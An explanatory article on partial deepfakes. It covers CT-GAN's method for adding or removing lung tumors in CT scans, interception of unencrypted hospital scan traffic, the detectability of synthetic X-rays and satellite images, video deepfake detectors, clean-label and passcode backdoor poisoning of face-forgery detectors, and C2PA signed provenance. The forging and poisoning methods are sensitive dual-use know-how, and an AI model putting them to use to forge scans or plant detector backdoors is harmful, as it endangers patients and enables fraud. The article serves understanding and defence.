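A radiologist often has only one scan of a patient and no second one to check it against. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and computes the density of the tissue at each point. Doctors treat the result as a measurement. If someone changes the numbers in one small region, the rest of the scan is still authentic and matches the patient, so doctors have little reason to suspect this kind of partial deepfake.

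### How software adds or removes a tumor

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built software that puts lung tumors into CT scans or takes them out. A lung scan can contain more than 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, which was far too many for the generative networks of the time. The software therefore works on one small cube:

1. It picks a place for the new tumor, or finds an existing one, and cuts out a cube of the scan around it.
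2. It rescales the cube to standard proportions and increases the contrast.
3. It blanks the middle of the cube, leaving a shell of real tissue.
4. A generative adversarial network fills the gap with tissue that fits the shell.
5. The software reverses the rescaling, adds noise like that in the rest of the scan and blends the cube back in.

The network's training determines what it puts in the gap. Mirsky and colleagues trained one network only on cubes that contained tumors 10 to 16 mm across, and another only on cubes with tiny, harmless nodules. They had 169 suitable tumors, but flipping, shifting and rotating them produced 11,323 training examples.

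The blending is a weighted average:

final voxel = w × generated voxel + (1 − w) × original voxel

The weight w shrinks towards the edge of the cube. Suppose a voxel near the edge had an original density of −800, on a scale where air is −1,000 and water is 0, and the network produced −200. If w is 0.25 there, the final value is −650, which is much closer to the original, so there is no visible border. The blanked part measures 16 voxels along each side, or 4,096 in total, roughly 0.003% of the scan.

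The context matters a great deal. When the researchers had software simply paste real tumors into ten healthy scans, a radiologist recognized all ten forgeries. The pasted tumors cut across airways and had the wrong noise. (The same radiologist also rejected three of ten genuine scans.)

### What three radiologists missed

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience first read 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. A screening program that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 analyzed the same scans. The table shows how many diagnoses were wrong.

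| Scans | Number | Radiologists' errors | Program's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor added | 30 | 89 of 90 (99%) | 30 of 30 |
| Tumors removed | 30 | 81 of 90 (90%) | 26 of 30 |
| Real cancer, unaltered | 10 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Healthy, unaltered | 10 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed counts. Its summary gives 94% for removals and reports that the program misdiagnosed every altered scan, which is a slight overstatement. The radiologists thought a third of the added tumors called for immediate surgery or a biopsy.

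The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumors and 87% of those with removed ones. The paper also gives averages of 70% and 90%, which seem to include the screening program's results. Each group had only five patients, so the 60% represents 9 of 15 readings, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%.

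The warning helped less with removals, probably because a removal leaves nothing to look at. The radiologists made 30 judgments about places where the software had removed a tumor, and only two were right. They also suspected removals at five unaltered places.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would hardly change the results, since the three agreed closely. But in the first test they agreed mostly because the forgeries fooled all of them. After the warning, one radiologist noticed a pattern that helped him or her identify several added tumors, so a larger group might well have differed more. All the scans came from the same public collection as the networks' training examples, and the forgeries might have been easier to detect in scans from other hospitals' machines. The radiologists also had no earlier scans or other test results for comparison, as doctors often do in practice.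 A biopsy might show that an added tumor isn't real, but by then the patient has already had an invasive procedure and a serious scare.

### Reaching the scans

An attacker also needs access to the files. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues connected a small device between a CT scanner and the archive that stores its images. They scanned a medical dummy and showed that they could intercept and alter the images before a radiologist saw them.

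The hospital did not properly encrypt scans on its internal network. One copy of the scan was sent unencrypted, and the contents of a second copy were readable even though it used a secure protocol. The software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospitals don't encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". The standard file format for scans can also hold a digital signature that would reveal any change, but the researchers had never seen a hospital archive use it. This was one hospital more than seven years ago, so it is weak evidence of how many are still exposed.

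### Can radiologists recognize a synthetic X-ray?

Most later studies have used flat X-rays that a model generated from scratch. These studies test whether experts can recognize an artificial image, which is easier than finding a small edit in a real one.

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues with 17 radiologists from six countries. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays, without knowing that ChatGPT had made half of them. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, only 41% of the radiologists mentioned AI. Once they knew the set included fakes, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Years of experience made no difference. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with smooth bones, straight spines and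 symmetrical lungs. But the radiologists diagnosed real and fake images equally well, with about 92% of diagnoses correct, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*.

Other results vary widely. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists correctly identified 86% of real X-rays and 74% of synthetic ones, and their accuracy rose to 96.7% when they voted as a group. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists couldn't decide which image was synthetic in about 42% of cases, and when they chose, they were right 50.4% of the time. The studies used different generators and tasks, so a single accuracy figure for radiologists means very little.

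In *GazeVaLM*, Wong, Tliba and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 16 radiologists, who averaged 80.1% accuracy. The radiologists' pupils were larger when they looked at real X-rays, even in a first round when they didn't know any were fake. The researchers take this as an unconscious sign of authenticity. But pupils also shrink when pictures are brighter, so a difference in brightness could explain the result.

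Images from newer generators seem to be harder to detect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, mixed 320 real X-rays of diseased patients with 1,280 synthetic ones from recent OpenAI and Google models. The models made half of the synthetic images from a written description alone and the other half from a description and a healthy person's X-ray. The second method is closer to tampering, although the model redrew the whole picture.

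Four radiologists caught 45% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the real images. They caught only 30% of the fakes that OpenAI's model had made from a real X-ray. On an equal mix of those fakes and real images, their accuracy would be about 61%, well below the 75% in Tordjman's experiment, though the comparison is loose because the radiologists and images were different. They probably did better than they would have if they hadn't known to look for fakes, but they still called only 38% of the images synthetic when 80% were.

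Doctors who had missed a fake X-ray picked it out about 80% of the time when the researchers showed it to them next to a real X-ray of the same disease. A doctor at work normally has no such pair to compare.

General AI models are not a reliable substitute. In Tordjman's experiment, four of them scored between 57% and 85% on the ChatGPT images, and the best was GPT-4o, the model that had made the fakes. The six models that Wong and colleagues tested scored between 50% and 71.7%, all below the radiologists' average, but their confidence ratings were still high.

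### Small edits to real images

In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) used ordinary inpainting software to erase polyps, tumors and other lesions from real medical images. Two trainee physicians then looked at 128 images, half of them edited, and tried to identify which ones. They scored AUCs of 0.54 and 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen edited image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unedited one.

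However, an unnoticed edit doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. The physicians still reported a disease in 55% of their readings of images whose lesions had been erased. Part of this was overcaution, since they also reported a disease in 36% of their readings of images that had never contained a lesion, according to Gurram's counts. Colonoscopy pictures were the only type in which the edited images looked as healthy as the healthy ones.

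Gurram also asked nine current AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether the lesions were there. They reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions as present. Gurram attributes this to the models partly ignoring the picture, not to their detecting the tampering. In training data, a question such as "Is there a polyp?" usually comes with a picture of a polyp, so "yes" is a good guess. When two of the models were tested on separating edited images from originals, they did little better than chance if the edit had left the lesion intact (0.52 to 0.55) and somewhat better if it had erased the lesion (0.70 to 0.75).

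A small model that Gurram trained on pairs of edited and unedited images reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. That is an improvement for unaltered images. But because the model reports what the image shows, it would usually miss a tumor that a forger had removed.

Such edits have become much easier to make. Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own networks, which took 26 hours each. For *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten existing image editors that follow written instructions, including some from OpenAI and Google, to make 60,000 forged chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Half of the forgeries add a disease and half remove one.

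### Detectors for altered CT scans

A detector can learn the traces left by the generator it was trained on, but an attacker may use a different one. *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained detectors on scans altered by one generator and tested them on scans altered by others. The forgeries came from *CT-GAN* and from M3DSynth, a collection of 8,577 altered scans made with three other generators.

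The researchers' detector reached an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier detector. It splits every slice of a scan into small patches, weights each patch by how much it contributes to the result, and then weights the slices in the same way. This prevents the healthy tissue that makes up most of the scan from masking a small forgery. The weights also indicate where a scan may have been altered, and the most heavily weighted point was inside the altered region about 71% of the time. When the researchers trained the detector only on the 2019 forgeries and tested it on forgeries made by a diffusion model, its AUC was 0.84.

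Even a detector with the better score would be hard to use in a hospital. Suppose it catches 90% of altered scans and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones, and five of a hospital's 50,000 scans in a year are forgeries. It would catch four or five of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Staff would soon ignore it unless they used it only on scans they already had reason to question. Both sets of forgeries also come from the same collection of lung scans, and Pontorno and colleagues say they still have to test scans from other hospitals' scanners and scans of other parts of the body.

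### One city in the style of another

Satellite images are measurements too. An analyst can work out the height of a building from its shadow, for example:

height = length of shadow × tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

With the sun at 45 degrees, a 40-meter shadow on level ground means a 40-meter building. Anyone who changes the shadow changes the measurement.

In 2021 the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues published a study of fake satellite images of Tacoma, a city in the US state of Washington. According to the University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021), they trained a model on pairs of street maps and satellite images of another city, either Seattle or Beijing. From a street map of Tacoma, the model then produced a satellite image of Tacoma in the style of that city.

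The Seattle version of the Tacoma neighborhood had low buildings and plenty of greenery, while the Beijing version had taller buildings whose shadows made the neighborhood look dark. Help Net Security's *AI can alter geospatial data to create deepfake geography* notes that the roads and building positions stayed similar in both, and that an untrained eye might not see the difference. Either image would therefore match a street map. Only someone who knew Tacoma or had another image of it could tell from the building heights, shadows and vegetation that the image was fake.

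Later generators leave different traces. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) found that images from generative adversarial networks have distortions in their fine detail, while those from diffusion models are more likely to have logical errors, such as disconnected structures or objects in implausible places. In its comparison of two kinds of detector, a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another, beat an older kind of network on every measure. That fits the logical errors, since a detector can only tell that a road leads nowhere by examining its surroundings.

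*SimLBR* (2026) tests such a detector on a collection of a million satellite images, half of them made by ten generators. It trains the detector on the output of only two generators to see how well it detects images from the other eight.

But all of those fakes are entirely synthetic. Someone who wants to hide a runway or add a few vehicles would alter a small part of a real image. There is far less data on such edits, so nobody can yet say with much confidence how well detectors find them. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* that existing collections either consist of fully generated images or don't record where the edits are. Their prototype has 30 carefully altered images and 30 authentic ones. If a detector caught 27 of the 30 forgeries, its true success rate could still be anywhere from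 about 74% to 97%.

### Tests and real incidents

All the tampering described so far took place in research. The hospital test altered images of a dummy, and Zhao's fake Tacoma was an academic demonstration. *MedForge* calls the manipulation of scans "not merely hypothetical", but supports this with examples of what forgers could do, such as insurance fraud, rather than an actual case. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, reviewed the research up to this autumn and found very little evidence linking medical deepfakes to patient harm.

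That is only slightly reassuring, because a successful forgery would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis. Fraud by patients seems more likely than a break-in at a hospital. Wang and colleagues warn that people could alter their own normal X-rays to show an illness and support an insurance or disability claim. They would already have the files, so they wouldn't need to get past the hospital's security. However, a fraudster can also submit a sick person's real scan under a false name, which requires no AI.

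Mirsky and colleagues describe how an attacker could extort a hospital by altering a few scans and demanding money to reveal which ones. If the hospital couldn't verify its files, it would have to doubt all of them, and the threat might work even if the attacker had altered none.

### When a forgery becomes training data

A forged scan can do harm again if a developer later trains a model on the hospital's archive. The radiologist who saw the added tumor wrote "cancer" in the report, so the label matches the image even though it is false for the patient. As with clean-label poison, a person who checks the training set will find nothing wrong.

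Suppose an archive has 10,000 scans, of which 500 are labeled "cancer" and 50 of those are forgeries. Only 0.5% of all the scans are forged, but 10% of the cancer examples are. If the forgeries all came from the same generator, they may share faint traces that the model could learn to treat as a sign of cancer. Scans with a tumor removed would instead train the model to classify patients with cancer as healthy.

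Forgeries in the test data can also hide the damage by inflating a model's score. Suppose a model finds 144 of 180 real cancers, or 80%, and all 20 forged ones because it has learned to spot the traces that forgery leaves. It scores 82% on the 200 scans, which is better than it will do on patients. Wang and colleagues list such overestimates among the risks of unlabeled synthetic X-rays, along with unrealistic patterns of disease in teaching collections.

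The same could happen with satellite images. Developers train mapping software on satellite images paired with street maps, and the fake images of Tacoma would pass a check that each image matches its map. The software would then learn what Tacoma's buildings look like from images of buildings that don't exist.

Altered scans can also end up in datasets without anyone intending it. M3DSynth's 8,577 altered scans come from the same public collection as the 888 originals that Mirsky and colleagues used, so there are almost ten altered scans for each of those originals. M3DSynth's researchers labeled the scans as altered, but labels can get lost when people copy files between datasets. A developer can still compare a suspicious M3DSynth scan with the public original, but an attacker who alters a scan inside a hospital may overwrite the only original.

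## Small edits inside real video, and the detectors meant to find them

A forger has to keep a video edit consistent from frame to frame, so a detector has more to check than in a single photograph. But nearly everything in a partial deepfake is authentic, as in an altered scan, and many detectors give the whole clip a single score.

Take a 5-second clip with 30 frames per second, or 150 frames in all. A forger changes half a second of it, which is 15 frames and just long enough to replace a word. Suppose a detector scores each frame from 0 (authentic) to 1 (fake), and gives 0.9 to the altered frames and 0.1 to the rest. The average is

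(15 × 0.9 + 135 × 0.1) / 150 = 0.18

A wholly synthetic clip would score 0.9. If the detector flags clips that score above 0.5, it passes the edited clip, even though it classified every frame correctly.

The same dilution happens within a frame. Many detectors first shrink each frame to 224 by 224 pixels. In a 1,280-by-720 frame, an altered patch of 100 by 100 pixels then shrinks to about 18 by 31 pixels, roughly 1% of the picture.

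A detector could use its highest frame score instead of the average, but this would produce more false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of authentic frames and the errors are independent, 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 78% of authentic 150-frame clips will contain at least one flagged frame. Neighboring frames look alike, so the errors would tend to cluster and the real figure would be lower, but false alarms would still be a problem.

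In some test collections, the edits take up an even smaller share of each video than the 10% in this example. According to *GEM-TFL* (2026), the forged segments in LAV-DF, a popular collection, average 0.65 seconds in videos of 8.58 seconds, or 7.6% of the running time. *Mining Forgery Traces from Reconstruction Error* (2026) reports a share of 3.6% in AV-Deepfake1M, a much larger collection.

### What FakePartsBench measured

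*FakeParts* (Brison, Daiboo and colleagues, 2025) introduces FakePartsBench, a benchmark of 25,000 fake clips and 16,000 real ones. Of the fakes, 12,000 are wholly synthetic and 13,000 are partial deepfakes of five kinds: swapped faces, objects removed by inpainting, scenery added beyond the frame's original edges (outpainting), recolored animals, and interpolated clips.

The word "partial" fits some of these poorly. In an interpolated clip, only the first and last of the 23 frames come from a real video, and software generates the 21 between them. None of the five kinds closely resembles the half-second edit in the example above.

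Brison and colleagues ran seven existing detectors on the clips and asked 80 people (60, according to an appendix) to each label 20 clips as real or fake. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of a "fake" verdict.

| Judge | Wholly synthetic | All partial | Inpainted only | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGVDet | 34.4 | 14.4 | 7.4 | 15.5 |
| CNNDetection | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| DeMamba | 38.0 | 17.3 | 8.9 | 19.1 |
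| UnivFD | 7.5 | 19.5 | 33.7 | 5.2 |
| NPR | 56.0 | 10.8 | 26.4 | 3.8 |
| FatFormer | 16.4 | 29.4 | 21.3 | 0.8 |
| C2P-CLIP | 16.0 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 0.4 |
| People | 76.6 | 70.0 | 58.8 | 24.2 |

The abstract says that partial deepfakes reduce human accuracy by over 30%. The introduction gives 30% in one place and over 40% in another, but the table shows a drop of 6.6 percentage points. If people gave about 400 labels to each group of fakes, that drop is barely larger than chance would produce.

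The recolored animals raise the average for partial fakes. People unsurprisingly flagged 98.3% of them, and without those clips the average falls to about 65%. Inpainted clips were the hardest to detect, at 58.8%. Since people also called 24.2% of real clips fake, some of that 58.8% must come from general suspicion. Subtracting the false alarms leaves 34.6 points for inpainted clips and 52.4 for wholly synthetic ones, a drop of about a third. The claim in the abstract is therefore roughly right for inpainting but not for partial deepfakes as a group.

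Even these figures may overstate how well people detect altered video. The real clips mostly ran at 28 frames per second with a resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels, while the outpainted clips ran at 8 frames per second and 576 by 320. People flagged 80% of the outpainted clips and often gave jitter and unnatural transitions as reasons, so they may just have noticed the choppy playback.

It is unclear from these results whether partial fakes are harder to detect than wholly synthetic clips. AIGVDet, DeMamba and NPR did worse on partial fakes, while UnivFD, FatFormer and C2P-CLIP did better. CNNDetection flagged almost no clips of any kind. Much of C2P-CLIP's lead comes from face swaps, all of which it caught. Without them, its average for partial fakes falls from 40.8% to 23%. The paper's text gives its inpainting score as 39%, but the table lists that figure under interpolation.

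AIGVDet and DeMamba gave inpainted clips lower fake scores than real clips. AIGVDet also averages the scores of an image part and a motion part, which diluted the higher score on face swaps. The motion part gave them 36.6% and the image part 6.7%, for an average of 21.6%.

All seven detectors had scored at least 84% in their developers' own tests, so their results here are poor for wholly synthetic clips too. Much of the drop probably occurred because the detectors had not been trained on these generators' output, a problem that applies whatever the size of the edit.

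### How well people recognize newer fakes

In the human study for *DF26* (2026), people watched 5-second clips without sound in 232 sessions. They recognized 52.6% of the fakes in this new collection, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two related ones. Participants did better than guessing, although *DF26* calls the 52.6% barely above chance. They wrongly called only about a quarter of the real clips fake, whereas guessing would have flagged real and fake clips at the same rate. Their accuracy comes to about 64% on an equal mix of the two.

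People identified 76.6% of the wholly synthetic clips in FakePartsBench as fake; those clips were made with generators from late 2024 and early 2025. *DF26* mixes generated and manipulated videos and removes the sound, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, the comparison suggests that a forger may no longer need to keep most of a real video to fool viewers.

Other recent results are in a similar range. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in a clip was the person named. They were right 80.8% of the time overall and 73.3% on fakes. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of still images, which give viewers no movement to go by, and reports that untrained people often do little better than guessing on high-quality fake faces.

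### How much the size of the edit matters

Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, tested how the size of an edit affects detection in still images. They tried three detectors, trained only on wholly synthetic pictures, on 337,272 inpainted images and 30,620 real ones. When the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, all three were close to guessing. The detectors did much better above 20%, but the best one matched its performance on wholly synthetic images only when the edit covered about 65% of the picture.

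The editing tool seemed to matter as well. The best detector had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.90 on images edited with four tools, including LaMa and PowerPaint, but only 0.41 to 0.45 on images edited with Adobe Firefly and the Flux models. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector generally rated real images as more likely to be edited than the edited ones. However, edits from the first group covered 56% of the picture on average and those from the second only 5.5%, so the effect of a better tool is hard to separate from that of a smaller edit.

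Reddy and Das (2026), in *RLDF*, avoided this problem by keeping the tool the same. They swapped whole faces with eight methods, then pasted only part of each new face, such as the eyes or the nose, back onto the original. They tested 12 detectors on the results. The table gives the detectors' average AUC for five of the methods, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Swapping method | Eyes only | Full face |
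|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| E4S | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| FaceDancer | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| FSGAN | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GHOST | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Smaller edits are clearly harder to detect on average. The gap almost disappears for E4S, which leaves visible borders around even a small patch. Some detectors are also exceptions. RECCE, for example, scored 0.73 on eyes from GHOST and 0.65 on full faces, although Reddy and Das write that accuracy always rises with the size of the region.

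They report an overall drop of 10.5% in AUC, which fits the table. Even so, nine of the 12 detectors did better on this collection than on older ones. All of them had trained on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and forged face videos, and Reddy and Das made their fakes from the same footage.

Reddy and Das also asked 37 people to rate 14 of the fakes from 0 (completely real) to 5 (completely fake), and the average rating was 2.34. This is weak evidence of how well people spot fakes in general, because a detector had already missed all 14 images and there were no real images for comparison.

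### Training detectors on partial edits

Reddy and Das's detector scores 256 small patches of the face separately and concentrates on the suspicious ones. It reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for ProDet, an existing detector without this feature. Both had trained only on full-face forgeries, so looking at small areas may not help much if the training examples contain no small edits.

Detectors are hard to train on short edits because most of the footage is real. In LAV-DF, a detector that called every moment authentic would be right 92.4% of the time. *Word-Anchored Temporal Forgery Localization* (2026) addresses this imbalance by training its detector on equal numbers of real and fake pieces.

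*LoCC* (2026) describes a detector that marks where a lip-sync edit begins and ends. In these edits, a forger changes the speech and redraws the mouth to match. Researchers grade such detectors by overlap, which is the time that the marked and true segments share divided by the time that either covers. On the LAV-DF dataset, the detector's average precision was 91% when a hit required an overlap of at least 0.5, 74% at 0.75 and 2.5% at 0.95.

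The last figure hardly matters, poor as it looks, because the threshold is so strict. An average forged segment lasts 0.65 seconds, or about 16 frames at 25 frames per second. If the detector misses one frame, the overlap is 15/16, or 0.94, which fails. When the required overlap is 0.5, a marked segment of the right length can be about 0.2 seconds early or late and still pass, which is close enough to show a person where to look.

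How well a detector works can depend heavily on how the edits were made. In *DiffFace-Edit*, Ding, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained eight programs to mark the altered pixels in partly edited faces. In one set of test images, only the edited region differed from the original, while in the other, the generator had also faintly changed the rest of the picture. The best program had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.94 on the first set and 0.05 on the second. None of the eight averaged more than 0.25 on the second set.

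These programs probably learn to detect contrast between untouched and generated pixels, and there is little contrast if the generator has changed every pixel. Pandolfini and colleagues point out that chat-based tools often redraw the whole picture by default, so this failure could be common. Training on the harder images helps. When Ding and colleagues trained on such images using only edits to ears, the average score was 0.51.

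A detector may not need examples of forgeries. In *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026) inserted short altered segments into real videos, then compared the features of each frame with those of the next. They looked for sudden jumps, which can mark where an insertion begins or ends. When this method reported a boundary, it was right 83% of the time, and it correctly passed 95% of authentic videos. When a classifier trained on real and fake images reported a manipulation, it was right only 47% of the time, and it missed most of the altered material. But an ordinary camera cut also causes a jump, and an edit that blends in gradually may not, so the frame-comparison method would be better at finding careless insertions.

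*Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (2026) applies a similar approach to still images. The method alters the picture slightly and measures how much each patch's features change, which produces a map of suspicious areas and not just a single score.

The newest detector, from November 2026, checks whether each part of a video fits its surroundings. *VICA* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a general video model that can fill in missing parts. It hides some regions of a 16-frame clip, has the model predict their features from what is still visible, then hides the other regions and repeats, so that every region is predicted while hidden. A small trained network compares the predictions with the actual features, both within the same moment and between neighboring moments.

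Large differences alone don't prove tampering, because the model also makes mistakes on authentic video. The network has to learn which kinds of difference matter, and it keeps the regions separate to avoid the dilution in the 5-second example. Lin and colleagues trained the part that locates edits on 2,292 clips altered by two inpainting tools, then tested it on edits from eight tools, six of which were not used in training. They report better results than earlier methods, including on the unfamiliar tools, which is encouraging, but a forger may use a newer editor than any in the test.

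### Poisoning the detector

An attacker can also tamper with the data used to train deepfake detectors. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in three face-forgery detectors this way in *Poisoned Forgery Face*. They added a faint trigger to 10% of the training videos from FaceForensics++ and left all the labels unchanged, as in the clean-label attacks on image classifiers. The trigger appeared only on real faces, so the detectors learned to treat it as a sign that a face is real, even on a deepfake.

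One of the detectors, Xception, trains on both real and forged faces and was easy to fool. The other two, SBI and Face X-ray, train only on real faces and make their own forgeries by blending them. This accidentally gives them some protection, because the blending copies the trigger into the forgeries. The trigger then appears on both real and fake faces, so the detector doesn't learn to link it to either. A visible patch like the one in *BadNets* had no effect on SBI. Liang and colleagues got around this by designing a trigger that the network responds to very differently once blending has shifted it slightly.

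To measure the backdoor's effect, they compared ordinary fakes with fakes that carried the trigger. The backdoor score in the table is the chance that the detector rates the fake with the trigger as more authentic than the ordinary one, so 0.5 means no effect.

| Detector | AUC, clean training | AUC, poisoned training | Backdoor score, FaceForensics++ | Backdoor score, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
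| Xception | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| SBI | 0.923 | 0.921 | 0.845 | 0.974 |
| Face X-ray | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.990 |

The first two columns cover ordinary test videos without the trigger, and they hardly differ.

The backdoor score only compares one fake with another, so a score of 0.845 doesn't mean that 84.5% of fakes get through. But the trigger had a large effect on SBI, lowering its average score for fakes from 56 to 16 out of 100. Liang and colleagues also tried four standard ways to repair a backdoored model, including further training on clean data. The backdoor score stayed between 0.81 and 0.86, and two of them slightly raised it.

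People didn't reliably notice the trigger either. Seventy-four participants reported signs of manipulation in 37% of the fake faces that carried it, compared with 50% to 88% for five older triggers.

In *Where the Devil Hides*, Yuan, Dong and Li (2025) attacked eight detectors by poisoning 5% of their training images. Their software uses a secret passcode to create a different invisible trigger for each face. The attack succeeded 90% to 98% of the time when the poisoned images had correct labels, and 99% to 100% of the time when the labels were false. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. A wrong passcode almost never worked, so a defender who had the software but not the passcode couldn't set off the backdoor to test for it. A dishonest data supplier could sell the passcode to forgers.

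The 5% excludes the decoys, which are correctly labeled images with triggers from other passcodes. Yuan and colleagues included many of these to teach the detectors to respond to only one passcode. In the experiment with false labels, they brought the total to 6,000 altered images out of 20,000, or 30%. That would be a lot for an outsider to slip in, but the supplier of the whole dataset could do it easily.

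The poisoned images in the same experiment were real faces labeled "fake", so the trigger made the detectors reject genuine faces. Someone who wanted to discredit an authentic video could add the trigger and cite the detector's result.

Systems that check identity have a similar weakness. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on programs that check whether a live person is in front of the camera. The poisoned programs accepted a spoofed face as live when a trigger was present, with little loss of accuracy otherwise.

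All of these attacks took place in the laboratory, but they are plausible outside it, partly because detector developers share so much data. All 12 detectors in Reddy and Das's test had been trained on FaceForensics++, and anyone who corrupted the copy that developers download could plant the same backdoor in many detectors at once.

A backdoor would help a forger most with fakes that detectors normally catch, such as full face swaps. Many current detectors already perform close to chance on small inpainted edits. They may improve as more developers train on partial edits, but some of the training sets are small. Poisoning 5% of the edited clips that Lin and colleagues used would take only about 115 clips. Neither Liang's team nor Yuan's tested a detector of this kind, so nobody knows whether 115 would be enough.

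## Records of origin: signed media, dataset checksums and legal duties

A developer who downloads training clips for a detector can't tell by looking whether someone has added a faint trigger, and a viewer often can't tell whether someone has replaced a word in a speech. Both could instead check a reliable record of the file's origin and later changes. This would work on a perfect forgery as well as on a crude one because it doesn't depend on how the file looks. Two cryptographic tools, the hash and the digital signature, make such a record hard to fake.

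### One changed pixel

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. If someone changes a single pixel in a photo, about half of those bits change, so the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. Anyone who knows the original hash can detect the edit without the original photo.

A toy version shows the arithmetic. Take a picture with four pixels, whose brightness values are 120, 64, 200 and 31. Multiply each value by its position, add the results and keep the remainder after dividing by 33:

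(1 × 120 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 200 + 4 × 31) mod 33 = 972 mod 33 = 15

If a forger raises the third pixel to 201, the total is 975 and the hash is 18. This toy hash is easy to cheat, since raising the first pixel by 3 and lowering the third by 1 leaves the total at 972. Nobody has published a practical way to alter a file while keeping its SHA-256 hash the same.

A hash is no use if the forger can replace it along with the picture. A digital signature prevents this with a pair of keys, a private one that only the signer has and a public one that anyone can use. In a miniature version of RSA, a widely used method, the private key might be 7 and the public key 3. The signer computes the signature from the hash:

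15⁷ mod 33 = 27

Anyone can then check it with the public key:

27³ mod 33 = 15

The result matches the original picture but not the altered one, whose hash is 18. To sign the altered picture, the forger would need the private key. That key is easy to work out here because 33 is 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. The viewer also has to know whose public key this is. A certificate connects the key to a name and is signed by an organization the viewer's software trusts.

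### From camera to viewer

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes the main standard for attaching signed records to pictures, audio and video. These records are known publicly as Content Credentials. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, each record, called a manifest, has three parts: assertions, such as when a camera took the picture; a claim that ties the assertions together; and a signature on the claim.

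Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* describes a complete chain that the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union demonstrated, with a Sony camera, the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro, a publishing tool built by CBC and a video player for the audience. Such a chain works roughly like this:

1. The camera hashes the recording, writes its assertions and signs the claim with a private key.
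2. An editor cuts the video, so the camera's hash no longer matches. When the editor exports the result, the software adds a second manifest with a new hash and keeps the first as part of the history.
3. The broadcaster adds a signed statement of its own identity. This is separate because C2PA's list of trusted certificates is meant for hardware and software, as IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025) explains. (IPTC is a standards body for the news industry.)
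4. The player recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks up the certificates.

A trusted time-stamp lets the player confirm, even years later, that a certificate was valid when the signer used it. An editor can remove an assertion, such as the location of a source in danger, but C2PA requires the new manifest to record the removal.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid manifest proves less than the word "authenticity" in the coalition's name might suggest. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard makes only two security claims: that software following it can detect tampering with the credentials, and that it can detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range", the part the hash doesn't cover. Some exclusion is unavoidable because a hash stored inside a file can't cover itself. But the paper criticizes the standard for allowing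 other metadata in this range too, since someone could alter that metadata without breaking the signature.

The signature also doesn't guarantee that the assertions are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that the signature certifies which key signed the metadata and that the metadata haven't changed since. If someone photographs a good print of a deepfake, the camera will correctly record that it took the picture, even though the content is fake.

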